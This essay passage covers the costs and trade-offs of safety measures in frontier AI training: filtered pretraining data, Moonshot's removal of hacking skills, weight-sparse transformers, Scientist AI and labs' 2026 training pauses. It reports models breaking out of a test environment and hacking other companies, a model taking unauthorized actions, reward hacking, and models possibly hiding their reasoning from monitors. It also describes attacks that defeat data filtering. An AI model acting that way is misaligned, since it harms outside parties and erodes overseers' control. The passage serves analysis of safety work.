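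The filter was cheap to run, costing about $6,000 for 80 H100 chips over a day and a half at $2 per chip-hour. Its language model used 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training did. Pretraining one of these models would cost about $50,000 at the chip prices and utilization used earlier for Chinese labs. The filter's share of the cost should be smaller for a frontier model, because the cost of filtering depends only on the amount of text, while the cost of training also depends on the size of the model.

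A filtering mistake would also be easier to correct than a bad architecture. If a lab found that its filter had removed too many documents, it could continue pretraining on those documents, which made up about 8% of the pretraining data in the strictest version. Filtering too little is harder to fix, because labs have no equally reliable way to remove knowledge from a trained model.

The protection has limits. The attack took 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100, so a determined attacker could go on for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, because the dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. The filtered models could also answer questions when the researchers gave them the relevant passage, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination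 of defenses withstood an attack that used both further training and a supplied passage.

Filtering may also do little about a model's dispositions. Other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in only a few documents, such as details of virology, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. If they are right, a lab can't prevent deception by filtering pretraining data.

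By 2025 several frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, though none explained exactly what they removed or how well it worked. High training costs therefore haven't ruled out all safety changes to large runs. Labs appear willing to make a change that is inexpensive and leaves the rest of the training recipe alone.

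### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model it announced in October 2026. During development, the company noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities kept rising with more post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to security material in mid-training, a stage after the main part of pretraining that uses more carefully selected data. It removed both before the release but kept general programming tasks.

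Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to find a way to run code of its choice. It had three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for four models:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
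|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the security material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Writing an exploit takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, and Moonshot had deliberately made the model better at programming. It is easier to filter out facts about a virus than programming skills that customers pay for.

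Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so the removal wasn't strictly a run-level change, and the model started with whatever K3 had learned about security in its original pretraining. Starting from K3 also made the comparison affordable, because Moonshot could develop both versions from the same model. A direct test of filtered pretraining would have required pretraining a 2.8-trillion-parameter model twice.

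Moonshot gave up little to do this. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The company's aim was also modest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid publishing a model more capable of cyberattacks than existing AI. An attacker could still download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher. Moonshot also had reasons besides safety to be careful, since China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week earlier. The case shows that a lab under strong competitive pressure will give up a little performance for safety in later training, but it provides no evidence about larger sacrifices or about pretraining.

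### A transformer that people can read

OpenAI's research on weight-sparse transformers is much more expensive. In an ordinary transformer, almost every parameter, or weight, affects every calculation at least slightly, so a single concept may be spread over many parts of the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which, after each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a model has less opportunity to mix unrelated concepts.

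The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. An early layer detects an opening quotation mark and records its kind. A later layer finds that mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. The model could still do a task when the researchers disabled everything except that task's circuit, and its performance dropped sharply when they disabled only the circuit.

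Another circuit keeps track of lists inside other lists. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so the signal should become too weak if the list is very long. When researchers tested long lists, the model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. An explanation that correctly predicts an unexpected failure is much stronger evidence of understanding than one that only sounds plausible. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which they can't do in ordinary models.

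A weight-sparse model, in which most weights are zero, needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. The chips labs use are efficient at multiplying full tables of numbers and gain little when most entries are zero. At 100 times the computing, a weight-sparse equivalent of a $500 million model would cost $50 billion to train, about as much as OpenAI's entire computing budget for 2026. Even a lab willing to take risks could refuse that expense. Gao and colleagues say such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

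The researchers propose two cheaper uses. One is to train a series of readable models, up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's flagship of 2020, to learn which kinds of circuits to look for in larger transformers. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would cost roughly $0.7 million at the prices used above, so a weight-sparse equivalent might cost $70 million to $700 million. Training methods have improved since 2020, which should lower this, but even this research model could cost as much as a flagship's final run. It would also require a technical advance, because the researchers haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

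The other use is to train a small weight-sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals. In early experiments, the researchers changed a signal for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model, translated the change through a bridge, and made the ordinary model more likely to write the other mark. They suggest building a sparse model only for an important behavior, such as deception. A lab could then do this research on a finished model instead of changing a training run, so it would not have to risk its flagship.

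### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to replace the training objective as well. He fears that both next-token pretraining and reinforcement learning can give a model unintended goals. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a system called Scientist AI, which is designed to understand the world and make predictions about it without having any preference about what happens.

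The central component is the Predictor. According to an abstract on Yoshua Bengio's website, training should make it approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement is true given all the evidence in a dataset. Each statement comes with context about its status, so the Predictor can distinguish "someone wrote that this drug works" from "this drug works". Imitating text doesn't require a model to make this distinction.

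A Predictor could also restrain other AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) explains that the Predictor would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm and block the action if the probability is too high. With a threshold of 1%, for example, it would block an action with an estimated 3% chance of causing harm. A frontier lab could then train its model as usual and run the Predictor alongside it, though the Predictor would have to understand the agent's actions well enough to judge them.

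The main published result is theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal argument that such a Predictor can honestly predict what agents will do without being an agent that chooses its outputs to achieve a goal. The argument concerns a system that has learned to approximate the right probabilities. Only training a large neural network can show whether it will learn to do this, including on questions unlike those in its training data.

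LawZero began in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, or until around now. Thirty million dollars is roughly the cost of one large test of a new architecture for a $500 million final run, and 1% of what Safe Superintelligence had raised by November 2025. LawZero has since announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025) and, in July, a donation of computing from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026), which it says will be essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Scientist AI is therefore exploration in the strict sense, and its developers depend on donors for the computing to find out whether it works.

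### What labs have promised and spent

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety research in July 2023, when it set up a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It said it would give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

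Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, it would have been smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing rather than a share of future computing. If a lab's computing quadruples every year, 20% of the original amount is only 5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two. The broken promise suggests that safety research lost out to other uses of computing, but it is little evidence that expensive final runs were the reason, because a company short of chips might turn down safety researchers' requests however it divides the rest between products, experiments and flagship models.

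OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its most capable models takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Unlike the 20% promised in 2023, this spending grows automatically as the models do more work. But it pays for applying safety methods that OpenAI already has, which makes it closer to exploitation than exploration. The same is true of Anthropic's decision to move about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, reported in Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Neither figure measures how much a lab spends on safety ideas that may fail.

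A larger budget for safety researchers wouldn't necessarily get run-level changes adopted. If OpenAI had given them 5% of its research compute in 2025, they would have had about $450 million, enough for 15 large tests at $30 million each. They could have found out whether a filter or a new objective works, but they would still have had to persuade whoever was responsible for the next flagship to include it.

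### Whether a lab would discard an expensive model

High training costs could also affect safety after the final run. Suppose a lab discovers a serious flaw that further training can't reliably fix. Whether it trains a replacement should depend on what the new run would cost, not on what it has already spent, although managers who approved the earlier spending may find that hard to accept. If the flaw would cost the lab $300 million in lost customers and legal claims, and the delay from retraining would cost $100 million, a new run costing $40 million would save the lab $160 million. A run costing $500 million would leave the lab $300 million worse off than keeping the flawed model, so it would keep the model.

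As with the choice of recipe, the lab has to weigh the cost of the run against what is at stake. If the flaw would cost the lab $3 billion, the lab should replace the $500 million model. But a lab counts only the harm it has to pay for. If most of the damage would fall on other people, it may keep a model that society would be better off without, and a higher price for a new run makes this more likely.

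The lab may not need to repeat the whole run. If the flaw came from reinforcement learning, the lab can return to the version of the model from before that stage. Flaws from pretraining are the most expensive to remove, which makes pretraining the riskiest stage at which to skip a safety measure.

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a flaw it had found late, but the case doesn't show whether cost affected its response. According to the online post *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, OpenAI had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during reinforcement learning. Rewarding reasoning that looks good could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. OpenAI said that the affected models showed no clear signs of this. If that is correct, there was little reason to replace them, whatever the cost. But a lab has more reason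 to accept a reassuring test result when replacing a model is expensive.

Two labs' decisions to pause training later that summer count against the idea that labs with expensive models won't stop for safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI also found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release while it improved its security and monitoring. When it disclosed this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it acknowledged great cost and delays to its research. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its own incidents, including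 one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a security test.

Under OpenAI's 2026 budget, two weeks of all its computing costs roughly $1.9 billion. The pause must have cost much less, because it affected only some of the work and OpenAI could use the chips for other things. But rivals were close behind, and OpenAI could have lost customers because of a delay.

During this time, OpenAI continued smaller training runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence that its models were behaving as intended. It held back the largest run until it knew more, which makes sense because tests should be more valuable when more is at stake. The prospect of a large run made the company more careful about safety without making its research less adventurous.

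However, pausing a model costs much less than discarding it. OpenAI kept Astra and announced it on September 3, 16 days after the disclosure, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*. The incidents were also impossible to overlook because the models had broken into other companies' systems. A lab might respond differently to a flaw that only its own researchers could see. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needs predictable, verifiable pacing instead of case-by-case decisions.

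### The safety case for a familiar recipe

Caution about changing architectures can also make models safer. Researchers have spent years learning how transformers fail and building tools to detect those failures, many of which depend on how current models work. OpenAI's monitoring system first uses small detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every token. When they find something suspicious, other AI systems examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. Those systems would have much less to read if the model reasoned in internal numbers instead of words. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned of this in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) and urged developers to consider it when choosing an architecture.

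A familiar architecture also lets researchers apply lessons from one model to the next. The long lists that caused errors in the weight-sparse transformers also caused errors in ordinary ones. A weakness found in one transformer gives researchers something to check in others, but it may not tell them much about a completely different architecture. If a lab switched to a different architecture just before its models became capable of serious harm, it would have to rebuild its tools when it most needed them.

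This argument is strongest against a new objective or an architecture whose reasoning is hidden. It would also apply to Scientist AI, whose developers would have to show that its formal guarantees are worth more than the practical experience a lab would give up. It is weaker against weight-sparse transformers, which are still transformers and easier to inspect, though far too expensive. It hardly applies to filtered pretraining data, because a filter leaves the architecture and the monitoring tools unchanged.

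Continuing to use a familiar training method also preserves its known problems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic identified their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the behavior behind the summer's incidents. Models trained to earn scores sometimes learn to do so in ways that nobody wanted, and using more compute on the same method may make them better at it. Monitors can catch some of this behavior, but they don't remove its cause.

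Labs don't apply the argument consistently either. DeepSeek and Moonshot have replaced large parts of the standard transformer to reduce the computation needed for long texts, and researchers have to adapt safety tools to those changes too. A lab that accepts this disruption to save computing can't cite disruption as a general reason to reject changes to training runs for safety. It would have to show that the specific change makes the model harder to monitor or costs too much for the protection it offers.
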